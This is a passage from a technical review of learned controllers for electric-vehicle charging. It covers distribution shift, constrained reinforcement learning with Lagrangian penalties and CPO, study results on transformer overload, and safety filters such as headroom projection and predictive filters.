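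An overall average can hide a loss of accuracy in extreme weather. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) classified between 6.2% and 9.8% of test hours on five grids as extreme weather. If the share is 8%, a forecaster with an error of 2.0% in ordinary hours and 4.3% in extreme ones averages 2.2%. Operators have started to treat such hours separately. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes an additional LSTM that forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads in some extreme weather. It also proposes a model that would show operators which weather patterns make a large forecast error more likely.

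### A fee and a pandemic

The errors described so far are deviations from a stable pattern. Sometimes the pattern itself changes, which researchers call distribution shift, and a controller trained on the old pattern keeps acting on it.

Charging in Caltech's garage was free for the first two and a half years. On 1 November 2018 the university introduced a fee of 12 cents per kWh, and the number of sessions and the energy delivered fell sharply. The peak in arrivals around 6 p.m. disappeared, presumably because people from the neighbourhood could now charge as cheaply at home. When Lee, Li and Low fitted their models to the following month, the best results for Caltech came from only 30 days of data, as older sessions dated from when charging was free. At JPL, where demand hardly changed when free charging ended, 60 days worked better.

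The pandemic caused a larger shift. By early 2021, distancing rules had greatly reduced the number of charging sessions and the energy drivers needed, and arrival times had changed. Demand recovered in 2022. A policy trained on 2019 charging patterns would have operated for about two years in conditions unlike its training data, and no software or sensor fault would have alerted anyone.

A controller can be retrained frequently, but this requires data from the new pattern, which arrive one day at a time. Until there are enough data, the controller needs a way to detect that its training no longer applies and a better control method to switch to.

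### Blending a network with an optimiser

Li and Sun's OOD-CHARGING algorithm runs an MPC planner and a neural network side by side. It moves from the network's command towards the planner's as evidence builds up that conditions are out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Every ten minutes, it raises or lowers the charging rates in a workplace car park with solar panels. The state contains the energy each car still needs and each charger's current rate. The penalty at each step grows with the squares of the undelivered energy, the charging rates and the adjustments.

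The planner is the MPC used at Caltech. It assumes that drivers' stated departure times and energy needs are correct and plans charging until the last car is due to leave. Its output, $\bar{a}_t$, is the first step of that plan. The neural policy uses a function $\tilde{Q}$, learned from past days, that estimates the total cost from now until the end of the day for any action. Its proposal, $\tilde{a}_t$, is the action with the lowest estimate.

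The warning sign is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares two successive estimates:

$$\mathsf{TD}_t = c_{t-1} + \max_{a'}\tilde{Q}_t(s_t,a') - \tilde{Q}_{t-1}$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the cost of the step just completed. Suppose the network estimated at noon that the rest of the day would cost 100. The next ten minutes cost 2, and the estimate for the remainder is now 110. The TD error is 12, because the day looks 12 more expensive than it did. If the network's estimates fit the present conditions, these errors should stay close to zero on average. (The paper prints a maximum in the formula. Since $\tilde{Q}$ estimates a cost and the policy picks the cheapest action, a minimum would be the usual choice.)

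The algorithm adds up the errors since the start of the day and uses the total to set a radius:

$$R_t = \Bigl[\,\lVert \tilde{a}_t-\bar{a}_t\rVert_2 - \beta\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\mathsf{TD}_\tau\Bigr]^+$$

The first term is the distance between the two proposals, $\beta$ sets how much the errors count, and the plus sign means a negative result becomes zero. The command is the point within $R_t$ of the planner's proposal that is closest to the network's.

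Suppose that, with two chargers, the planner proposes leaving both rates unchanged and the network proposes raising them by 1.2 and 1.6. The distance between the proposals is 2. If $\beta=1$ and the errors so far add up to 0.8, the radius is 1.2, so the command goes 60% of the way from the planner's proposal to the network's and raises the rates by 0.72 and 0.96. Once the errors add up to 2, the command is the planner's proposal. The command is always the network's proposal if $\beta=0$ and the planner's if $\beta$ is infinite.

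This has three weaknesses. The warning comes only after costs have started to diverge, so the controller acts on the wrong pattern for a while. Positive and negative errors also cancel in the sum, so a morning with lower costs than predicted can offset an afternoon with higher ones and prevent a warning. Finally, the planner behind the network relies on the drivers' entries, which were the least accurate predictions in the Caltech comparison.

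### What the theorem guarantees

Li and Sun's theorem uses two terms, consistency and robustness, from the study of algorithms that use fallible predictions. Here the prediction is $\tilde{Q}$, and its error $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the estimated and the true cost-to-go, averaged over the day. Performance is measured by the policy's expected cost divided by the lowest possible expected cost, $J(\pi)/J^\star$. A policy is $k$-consistent if this ratio is at most $k$ when the prediction is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), and $l$-robust if the ratio is at most $l$ for every $\varepsilon$, however large.

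According to the theorem, some value of $\beta$ achieves both consistency, with $k=1+\mathcal{O}(\overline{W})$, and robustness, with $l=\mathsf{RoE}(\mathsf{MPC})+\mathcal{O}(\overline{W})+o(1)$. $\mathsf{RoE}(\mathsf{MPC})$ is the planner's own ratio, $\overline{W}$ is the largest disturbance that arrivals and sunshine can cause in one step, and $o(1)$ vanishes as the number of steps grows. With a perfect network, the expected cost is close to the optimum, and with a useless one it is not much worse than the planner's.

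"Close" and "not much" depend on $\overline{W}$, and the arrival of a car that needs 40 kWh is a large disturbance. The theorem also bounds the ratio of the planner's cost to the optimal cost, but even with the tightest constants that the paper's experiment allows, this bound exceeds a billion. The planner does far better in practice, so the result is best read as a statement about the algorithm's structure, not as a performance estimate for a real site.

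The guarantee applies to expected cost, not to grid limits. The model caps total charging power, but only by assumption, since its equations clip any charging rate that exceeds the cap. The cap is also fixed, whereas the spare capacity on a real street changes with household load. A policy could therefore satisfy the theorem and still overload a transformer.

### Results before and after the shift

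Li and Sun trained the network for 800 simulated days on the sessions of 1 May 2019 with strong sun, then switched to the sessions of 1 July 2021 with none and let it keep learning. The table shows average rewards in thousands for the 200 simulated days before the switch and for days 1,000 to 1,200. Values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Before the shift | After the shift | Standard deviation (before / after) |
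|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone ($\beta=0$) | −2.380 | −3.780 | 0.91 / 1.77 |
| Blend, $\beta=0.1$ | −1.813 | −2.386 | 0.45 / 0.88 |
| Blend, $\beta=1$ | −1.827 | −2.320 | 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Blend, $\beta=10$ | −2.155 | −2.192 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| MPC alone ($\beta=\infty$) | −2.153 | −2.153 | – |

The network alone did worse than MPC on familiar days and far worse after the shift. With $\beta=1$, the blend beat MPC by 15% before the shift and trailed it by 8% afterwards. Although the network was worse overall, adding it probably helped before the shift because it was better than MPC in some situations and much worse in others, and the TD error helped to separate them.

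On these figures, the blend with $\beta=1$ would outperform MPC overall if fewer than about two-thirds of days came from the shifted conditions. Its advantage before the shift is fairly clear over ten runs. Its deficit afterwards is only slightly larger than the statistical noise, if the standard deviations describe the spread between runs.

The set-up limits what the results can show. The simulated station had two chargers, compared with 54 in the Caltech garage, and each period reused the sessions of a single day. Sunshine and driving habits changed at the same time, so the table can't separate their effects. MPC scored the same in both periods because Li and Sun normalised the rewards to make it do so, so its scores don't measure its resilience.

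The table also leaves out the first 200 days after the switch, when a controller without fresh data would do the most harm. By the second column, the network had already trained on the new conditions for 200 simulated days and was still 76% worse than MPC. The operator also has to choose $\beta$ before knowing whether a shift will come. The best value before the shift was 0.1, but MPC alone did best after it.

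### Training for a range of habits

Another approach is to prepare the controller for the shift during training. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, simulate a house in Wellington, New Zealand, with a heat pump, solar panels, a 13.5 kWh home battery and a 70 kWh car that can also power the house. The car should be at least 80% charged when it leaves each day, and the rooms should stay within a comfortable temperature range. The controller learns from 2023 data, including a national travel survey, and the test covers 2024.

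"Distributionally robust" means that the requirement must hold for every plausible distribution of driving habits, where ordinary training considers only the one fitted to the survey. Formally,

$$\sup_{\nu:\,W_2(\nu,\hat{\nu})\le\epsilon}\;\Pr_{\xi\sim\nu}\bigl(Z>D\bigr)\le\eta$$

where $\xi$ is a day's departure time, return time and trip length, $\hat{\nu}$ is the fitted distribution, and $W_2$ measures how far another distribution $\nu$ lies from it. $Z$ is the total shortfall in the car's charge over a week, $D$ the permitted amount, and $\eta$ is 10%. Since an RL algorithm can't enforce this directly, the study proves that a stricter limit on the average is sufficient:

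$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\nu}}[Z]\le D-\epsilon L-\frac{B}{\sqrt{\eta}}$$

$L$ is the most the shortfall can change per unit change in habits, and $B$ is half the range of possible shortfalls. The term $\epsilon L$ allows for changed habits, and the last term allows for rare bad weeks. In training, Yuan and colleagues replace $B$ with the spread they observe, which makes the guarantee approximate. They also make each training day harder by altering it within the distance $\epsilon$.

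With the chosen $\epsilon$, the allowance corresponds to a shift of only about 15 minutes in one departure or 5 km in one trip. A much larger allowance would use up the permitted shortfall and leave the algorithm with no limit it could meet.

A safety layer, which the study calls a boundary guard, checks every command before the house carries it out. If the car could no longer reach 80% charge by departure, the guard raises the charging power. The table compares five controllers over the test year with realistic errors in the forecasts of temperature, sunshine and price.

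| Controller | Annual cost (NZ$) | Days the car left below 80% | Hours outside the comfort range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust RL with guard | 3,266 | 0 | 103 |
| Fixed rules | 3,575 | 0 | 329 |
| MPC | 2,683 | 4 | 1,443 |
| RL with fixed penalties (PPO) | 3,260 | 73 | 3,325 |
| PPO with a one-step correction | 3,062 | 0 | 726 |

Model predictive control (MPC) had by far the lowest bill. With perfect forecasts it spent 103 hours outside the comfort range, and forecast errors mostly hurt its control of the temperature. The learned controllers' performance hardly changed as the forecasts got worse, because they use a forecast as one input among several and the guard acts on the measured temperature.

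Yuan and colleagues then changed the driver's habits without retraining the controllers. The median departure moved 2.6 hours earlier, the median return moved 5 hours later, and the median trip became 3.1 times longer. MPC's missed departures rose from 5 to 14 in the year. The robust controller and the others that had met every requirement before the change each missed at most one departure. The robust controller's annual cost rose by 6.99%, compared with 8.68% for a version trained without the robust constraint.

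The robust controller's bill is more stable than the ordinary version's, but it is still higher. The robust controller cost NZ$3,273 a year before the shift and the ordinary version NZ$3,109, so after the increases they would cost about NZ$3,500 and NZ$3,380. Before the shift, the controller without robust training also missed no departures, while the controller without the guard missed 122, so robust training does not explain the punctual departures.

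The guard also seems to have had an advantage over MPC. Its formula counts the hours left until departure, so it presumably received each day's true departure time, while MPC planned for 8 a.m. every day. In a real house, the driver would have to provide that time or the system would have to predict it. The shift in driving also required little extra energy. The median trip grew from about 4 km to about 12 km, which uses roughly 2 kWh, and the car still had over nine hours overnight to recharge. The study doesn't model a street transformer, so it can't show how the emergency charging would affect one.

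### Small errors with large effects

OOD-CHARGING's theorem covers a perfect network and an arbitrarily bad one, but real predictions are nearly always slightly wrong. Researchers often look for Pareto-optimal algorithms, meaning that no other algorithm has both better consistency and better robustness. Benomar and Perchet (2025) show in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that even a tiny prediction error can reduce such an algorithm's performance to the worst case.

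The clearest example is a search for a target on an endless line, given a prediction of its position. At one setting, a searcher using the best-balanced algorithm walks at most 3 times the target's distance if the prediction is exact, and at most 9 times if it is wrong. The searcher goes back and forth in growing stretches, with lengths chosen so that one ends exactly at the predicted spot. If the target is a metre beyond that spot, the searcher turns round just short of it, explores the other side of the line, and comes back, walking almost 9 times the target's distance in total. If the target is a metre closer than predicted, the error does hardly any harm.

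One-way trading is a closer match to charging. In this problem, a seller with a fixed stock faces a changing price and has a prediction of the highest one. A car that sells stored energy to the grid is in this position. If its controller waits for a predicted peak of 50 cents and the price peaks at 49, the car may have to sell at whatever the final price is. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) cites a proof that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for one-way trading is brittle.

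Giving up some performance when the prediction is perfect can make an algorithm less brittle. Benomar and Perchet multiply the prediction in the search problem by a random factor slightly above one. With an average increase of 10%, the guarantee for a perfect prediction weakens from 3 to 3.2 times the target's distance. But if the prediction falls 1% short, the expected distance is at most 4.4 times the target's distance, whereas the original algorithm could reach 9. The worst case stays at 9. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), however, methods for avoiding brittleness can do worse over a wide range of errors, including when the prediction is very accurate. The right choice therefore depends on how large the errors usually are.

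Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that the true error isn't available while the algorithm is running, so a working system needs a timely substitute, such as the temporal-difference (TD) error, or a fallback that it can reverse.

A small forecast error causes only a small overload, but it can still push a site over its grid limit. Suppose the 42 kW site has 19 kW of expected headroom, and errors in the load forecast are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 kW. A controller that uses all 19 kW for charging will exceed the limit on half of such evenings. Leaving 5 kW unused lowers that share to about 5%, but also reduces charging power by about a quarter.

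## Can the grid's limits be taught during training?

A fixed penalty prevents overloads only if it is high enough (above 65 cents per kWh in the earlier example), and a developer rarely knows in advance how high that is. In constrained training, the developer instead specifies the limits, such as no overloads, and the training program searches for penalties that make the policy meet them.

The usual formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. It is an ordinary RL problem with extra quantities, called costs, that the program counts separately from the reward, and a limit on the average of each cost. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues write the problem for the 42 kW site as

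$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon^{\text{ov}}]\le 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[1-\epsilon^{\text{usr}}]\le 0.05$$

The reward $r_t$ measures how closely charging follows the power the operator bought. The day's overload in kWh is $\epsilon^{\text{ov}}$. Satisfaction, $\epsilon^{\text{usr}}$, is the average over the day's cars of each car's battery level at departure as a share of its target. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the days that policy $\pi$ might face.

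### A price that rises until the overloads stop

The most common way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward, $C(\pi)$ the average cost and $d$ its limit, the program trains the policy to maximise

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

and after each batch of training days it updates the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda+K\,(C(\pi)-d)\bigr\}$$

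The price rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. In the cents example, suppose the price starts at 40 cents and rises by 5 cents after every batch that contains overloads. After six such batches, the price is 70 cents and overloading is no longer profitable.

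A fixed penalty that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) found this in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, using six simulated robots whose motors had to stay below 25% average torque. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 left two robots over the limit and made a third so cautious that it earned no reward. With a weight learned during training, the third robot earned a reward of 1,547. Three of the six robots exceeded the limit slightly under the learned weight, the worst at 26.7%. Tessler and colleagues also proved that the method converges to a policy that meets the constraint, assuming that training doesn't get stuck at a policy that breaks it and that the weight changes much more slowly than the policy.

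The penalty's slow adjustment is also a weakness. The penalty depends on the sum of past violations, so it is still high when the overloads stop, and the policy becomes too cautious. The penalty then falls until overloads return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern as badly tuned integral control, a familiar engineering problem. They added a proportional term, which reacts to the latest violation, and a derivative term, which reacts to the trend in violations. Both terms damped the oscillations.

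Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use the integral and proportional terms. Their price for overload in batch $n$ is

$$\lambda_n=\Xi_n+5v_n,\qquad \Xi_n=\Xi_{n-1}+2v_n$$

where $v_n$ is the batch's average overload in kWh a day and $\Xi$ starts at 10. If the first batch averages 3 kWh, $\Xi$ rises to 16 and the price to 31. If the next averages 1 kWh, $\Xi$ is 18 and the price 23. Once the overloads stop, the price settles at 18. It can't go any lower, because the limit is zero and overload is never negative.

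This method requires tuning the gains, which are 5 and 2 here, instead of a penalty weight. Results can be very sensitive to the gains. In a simulated car-pushing task in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), cutting the derivative gain from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to nearly 100%. *LOCU* (2026) reports that when several constraints interact, training is stable only in a narrow range of gains. The charging study's results were less sensitive. The same gains worked at both sites, and the other settings it tried changed overload too little to measure.

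### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO). At each update, CPO searches a small neighbourhood of the current policy, called the trust region, for the best policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. It does not carry a penalty weight from one update to the next. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost and disregards the reward.

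CPO's advantage is a guarantee that covers every update during training:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$J_C$ is the expected cost with later costs discounted by $\gamma$ per step, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost from the new policy's choice in any one state. With typical settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 1 kWh, the guarantee would allow overload to exceed the limit by 1,400 kWh. CPO usually stays far closer to the limit than this, but Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

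### Two sites and 100 days

*Network-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimal EV Charging Control*, by Wu, Scaglione and colleagues, had already used multipliers for line and battery limits on a 14-bus test network. None of the earlier charging methods that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues compared treated the transformer's limit as a constraint. Their November 2026 study does, at two simulated sites. One is the 42 kW transformer with twenty ports. The other is a district modelled on a Dutch network, with 600 ports, 122 substations and about a thousand charging sessions a day.

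For safety, the learned controller's training counts as overload anything above 95% of the real limit, and it requires 98% satisfaction where the operator needs 95%. The comparison includes:

- two rules, charging as fast as possible and round-robin;
- DDPG (the forerunner of TD3) and PPO, two RL algorithms that learn only to follow the purchased power and receive no data on the transformer;
- CPO, with a limit of zero on overload and no requirement to serve drivers;
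- the new controller with fixed prices of 100 for overload and 50 for poor service;
- an optimiser that knows the whole day in advance.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained each learned controller five times from different random seeds and tested every controller on the same 100 days. That gives 500 test days for each learned controller, though only 100 of them differ. The tracking error is the gap between the power bought and the power delivered, added up over the day. These are the results for the 42 kW transformer:

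| Controller | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Satisfaction | Tracking error (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 5.23 | 63% | 130.9 | 0.998 | 143.0 |
| Round-robin | 1.86 | 49% | 122.7 | 0.974 | 100.0 |
| DDPG | 5.58 | 67.6% | 129.9 | 0.995 | 129.6 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 18% | 76.4 | 0.873 | 151.0 |
| CPO | 0 | 0% | 12.4 | 0.691 | 210.8 |
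| Fixed prices | 0.0004 | 0.4% | 116.9 | 0.975 | 123.5 |
| Self-tuning prices | 0.0014 | 0.6% | 122.4 | 0.985 | 122.2 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0 | 0% | 128.5 | 0.994 | 94.2 |

Round-robin exceeded the transformer's limit by as much as 19.3 kW, or 46%. The self-tuning controller delivered about as much energy but overloaded the transformer in three of 48,000 quarter-hour intervals, by at most 1.6 kW. Its satisfaction score was only slightly higher, but the scores span a narrow range because cars arrive partly charged. CPO's 0.691 is close to the score for no charging at all.

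CPO served drivers poorly because of how the study set it up. The overload limit was zero, so any overload in a batch counted as a breach, and between 89 and 116 of CPO's 123 updates were recovery steps. The easiest way to reduce overload is to stop charging, and nothing in the set-up discouraged that.

The self-tuning controller avoided overload, but its tracking error was 22% higher than round-robin's. Round-robin was hard to beat here because its error was only 6% above that of perfect hindsight. Scaling round-robin's commands down at run time to fit the headroom eliminated overload and raised its error to just 102.3 kWh. At this site, the capped round-robin rule therefore tracked the purchased power better than the learned controller, although it left drivers with somewhat less charge.

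The learned controller did better in the district:

| Controller | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Satisfaction | Tracking error (kWh/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 3.98 | 76% | 11,919 | 0.997 | 5,727 |
| Round-robin | 3.59 | 77% | 9,891 | 0.959 | 3,411 |
| DDPG | 1.33 | 54.8% | 6,370 | 0.823 | 7,756 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 59% | 5,846 | 0.845 | 7,502 |
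| CPO | 0.0041 | 3.4% | 1,269 | 0.686 | 12,036 |
| Fixed prices | 0.0019 | 0.6% | 11,514 | 0.988 | 2,526 |
| Self-tuning prices | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 11,510 | 0.989 | 2,494 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0 | 0% | 11,740 | 0.994 | 1,562 |

The self-tuning controller delivered 16% more energy than round-robin, with 27% lower tracking error and almost no overload. Its tracking error was still 60% higher than with perfect hindsight, which suggests more room for improvement here than on the small site.

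### How much the self-tuning adds

The fixed-price version did equally well in the district, although nobody had tuned its prices. On the 42 kW site it served drivers slightly worse. To see how much the choice of prices matters, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained shorter runs on that site with different fixed pairs, using two or three seeds for each:

| Price on overload | Price on poor service | Energy delivered (kWh/day) | Satisfaction | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload |
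|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 119.9 | 0.978 | 0.011 | 4% |
| 10 | 50 | 118.3 | 0.974 | 1.051 | 27% |
| 100 | 5 | 107.6 | 0.955 | 0.010 | 3% |
| 500 | 50 | 101.1 | 0.942 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 92.1 | 0.922 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Self-tuning (overload price ended at 54) | | 114.7 | 0.970 | 0.003 | 0.7% |

In the second row, as in the cents example, poor service carried a larger penalty than overload. The highest penalty cut the energy delivered by a fifth compared with self-tuning. The best fixed pair, 10 and 5, served drivers better than the self-tuning version and followed the purchased power more closely, but caused slightly more overload. Self-tuning therefore helps mainly by avoiding a new search at every site, and it doesn't necessarily find a better policy.

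Raising the penalty for overloads during training cannot make a policy obey a limit that it has no means of meeting. When the study capped the network's correction to the round-robin command at a quarter of a port's range, the network could no longer cancel that rule's worst commands. Overload occurred on 37% of days, and the penalty weight had reached 342 by the end of training and was still rising. A penalty weight that keeps rising is a sign that the target may be out of reach.

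The policy also needs to observe the limit. Without data on the transformer's limit and the other load, the controller delivered only about half as much energy and still overloaded the transformer on 5% of days. With faulty data, overloads occurred on 22.6% of days if port data arrived 15 minutes late, 13.4% if each port had a 10% chance of reporting "charging" as "full" or the reverse, and 6.4% if the household load reading was one interval old. By comparison, overloads occurred on 49% of days with round-robin and 0.6% with the controller and perfect data.

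In its first training batch on the 42 kW site, the learner overloaded the transformer more than round-robin did, so Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues recommend training only in simulation. All their results also come from simulation. The simulator does not model transformer temperature, and the district's demand-response event is identical every day. They did not tune the baselines, and DDPG and PPO could not learn about the transformer, so the comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Overload was near zero in these tests, but this is not guaranteed for any single interval. They advise against using the controller without reliable live data, or without retraining when a site changes. They would add the run-time cap where even small overloads are unacceptable.

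### An average is weaker than a limit at every moment

A constraint on average overload can permit rare, severe overloads. If the limit is an average of 1 kWh a day, a policy can run 4 kW over the limit for 15 minutes every day. Another can have no overload on 19 days out of 20 and run 20 kW over the limit for an hour on the twentieth. The second policy would load a 42 kW transformer to 62 kW and might blow a fuse. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) makes the same objection to CPO and multiplier methods, since a single violation can trip a feeder (a line that supplies a neighbourhood).

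Setting the limit to zero closes this gap in theory, because overload can't be negative and so averages zero only if practically every day is free of it. But the training program estimates the average only from the days it has simulated. If the worst conditions come up on five evenings a year, as in the earlier example, about a quarter of 100-day batches will contain none of them, and those batches will not raise the price. The average also covers only the kinds of days that the simulator produces.

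Average satisfaction also hides poor service. With self-tuning prices, the average was 0.985 on the 42 kW site, but 9% of cars left with less than 95% of their target and 2% with less than 80%.

A stricter formulation requires the controller to stay within its limits at every step. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this a state-wise constrained Markov decision process. It needs a separate penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) for every state, and a charging site has infinitely many states. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second neural network to supply these multipliers. At a charging site, such a network could set a high multiplier for a full car park during a demand-response event and a low one for a quiet night.

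A network that sets a separate Lagrange multiplier (the weight on violating a limit) for each state tends to oscillate even more than a single multiplier, because changing the multiplier for one state also changes it for similar states. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect before the multipliers have adjusted. They also compute a target multiplier for each state and train the network to match it. Their method beat earlier algorithms on both safety and reward, and they prove that it converges under standard assumptions. But a network that has only approximately learned the right multipliers still can't guarantee that the controller stays within the limit at every step.

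### Other approaches from 2026

A site can be within its limits now but already heading for a failure. If three cars each need 11 kWh in the next hour and the transformer has 19 kW of headroom, the controller will have to overload it or leave at least one car without the energy it needs. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains a function to anticipate such cases. It scores each state from 0 to 1, where 0 means the current policy will never break a limit from that state.

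Their training program then calculates one change to the policy that would raise the reward and another that would lower the risk. If the two conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other and combines what is left. Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both reward and risk if the calculations are exact and the steps are small, but in practice the program has only estimates. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the method kept within the limits from every starting state they tested, and its results averaged 1.05% short of the optimum. They have not tested it on charging.

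*Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds some of the limits into the policy. The network chooses only some of the grid's variables, such as generator output, and a solver calculates the rest from the power-flow equations. Each car also gets a minimum charging power, enough to supply the energy it still needs minus the most it could take in later steps. With hourly steps, a car that needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger can wait while it has three hours left, but must charge at full power once it has two.

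On three test networks, the method gave every car the energy it needed, compared with 66–92% of cars under CPO and three other constrained RL methods. Costs were 7–13% higher than with MPC, but on the largest network the calculation took 5 seconds instead of 86 minutes. The power-balance error there was 0.41, far below the other RL methods' 164 or more, but not negligible. The test was also lenient, because each car stayed for eight hours and needed just over three hours of charging. On a crowded evening, the minimum charging requirements of several cars could together exceed the transformer's headroom. The method also needs to know when each car will leave.

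*HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) tested constrained training in a severe case, simulating five Australian distribution networks with 200 to 3,218 cars, one at every house. It trained a shared policy with a separate self-adjusting voltage penalty for each bus. Over 100 test days, 3.9–7.7% of hourly voltages were still outside the permitted band, which is one to two hours a day at an average bus. Correcting the commands at run time reduced this to 0.5–3.4%.

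## What stops an unsafe command, and what takes over when control is lost?

Constrained training makes unsafe commands rare but cannot rule one out in any given quarter-hour. Operators can therefore add a safety layer that checks each command just before it goes to the chargers and changes any that would break a limit. The layer needs live data and a working server. If either fails, protection depends on simpler safeguards: a schedule stored in the charger, a current limiter on the site, the network company's right to cap charging, and finally a fuse.

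### Scaling commands to fit the headroom

The simplest safety layer is headroom projection, which multiplies all charging commands by the same factor so that they fit the room left on the transformer. Let $L$ be the transformer's limit, $H$ the load of the homes behind it, $m$ a safety margin and $u_i$ the power requested for port $i$. The factor $\alpha$ has to satisfy

$$H+\alpha\sum_i u_i\le(1-m)L$$

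The largest such factor that doesn't raise any command is

$$\alpha=\min\Bigl\{1,\;\frac{[(1-m)L-H]^+}{\sum_i u_i}\Bigr\}$$

where the plus sign turns a negative headroom into zero.

Suppose the homes on the 42 kW site use 28 kW and the margin is 5%. The layer may load the transformer to 39.9 kW, which leaves 11.9 kW for cars. If the policy requests 20 kW, the layer multiplies each car's power by about 0.6, so a car due to get 11 kW gets 6.5 kW and one due to get 9 kW gets 5.4 kW.

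The method doesn't need departure times or battery levels, because a car never draws more than its command allows. It does need an accurate estimate of household load. If the homes actually use 31 kW, the total reaches 42.9 kW and exceeds the limit. The margin is 2.1 kW, so any larger underestimate causes an overload. Covering a 3 kW error would take a margin of just over 7%.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues added the projection, with no margin, to versions of their controller that had been trained for less time. It removed all overload. It reduced the energy delivered by 0.035% for the learned controller, whose commands nearly always met the limits already, and by 1.9% for round-robin. However, the projection received the exact household load in this test, so the result doesn't show how it performs with inaccurate load data, which is its main weakness.

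Scaling also conflicts with the 6-amp minimum. If the 20 kW request consists of four cars at 5 kW, the factor gives each about 3 kW, or 4.3 amps, which the charger can't signal. Rounding down to zero stops all four cars, while rounding up to 6 amps draws 16.6 kW, almost 5 kW more than the headroom. A practical layer would let two cars charge at 5 kW while the other two wait.

### Looking for a safe continuation

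Headroom projection considers only the next interval, so it can allow a command that is harmless now but leaves no good option later. Suppose two cars on the 42 kW site each need 11 kWh by 8 p.m. At 6 p.m. the headroom is 19 kW, but a demand-response event will cut it to 7 kW at 7 p.m. If the policy proposes only 5 kW for the first hour, the projection lets the command through. At 7 p.m. the cars still need 17 kWh, but they can draw only 7 kWh by 8 p.m. without exceeding the limit. To meet the drivers' targets within the limit, the cars must take at least 15 kWh in the first hour.

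A predictive safety filter tests for this. Wabersich and Zeilinger described the general method in the journal *Automatica* in 2021. At each step, the filter solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\|v_0-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,v_k),\quad (x_k,v_k)\ \text{within limits},\quad x_N\in S$$

Here $u$ is the command the policy proposes, $v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}$ is a backup plan for the next $N$ steps, $x_k$ is the predicted state of the site, and $f$ is the model that predicts it. $S$ is a set of states from which some simple rule can keep the site within its limits indefinitely. If a valid plan can begin with $u$, the filter passes $u$ unchanged. Otherwise it sends the nearest command that can begin a valid plan. If the filter finds no plan at a later step, it carries out the next command of the last plan it found. With an exact model, a site that starts safe stays safe, because the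 previous plan always supplies a valid next step.

A predictive filter's calculation resembles model predictive control (MPC). According to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), MPC looks for the best plan, while the filter leaves the main controller alone unless safety is at risk. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports that predictive filters can also handle limits that change during operation, which the two other main types of filter cannot. Charging needs this because demand response changes the limit. The loader study uses a conservative margin to allow for errors in its model, and a charging filter would need one too.

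If overload is the only concern, a charging site can always fall back on pausing every car, so checking one step is enough, provided that pausing is fast. The British randomised delay can slow a reduction by ten minutes, which weakens this fallback. Pausing also doesn't protect drivers' charging targets, and a filter that does needs their departure times. Where these are available, the minimum charging power that Yan and colleagues assign to each car is a simpler substitute, since it turns a requirement for the whole stay into a limit on the present step.

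### Why voltage limits are harder to check

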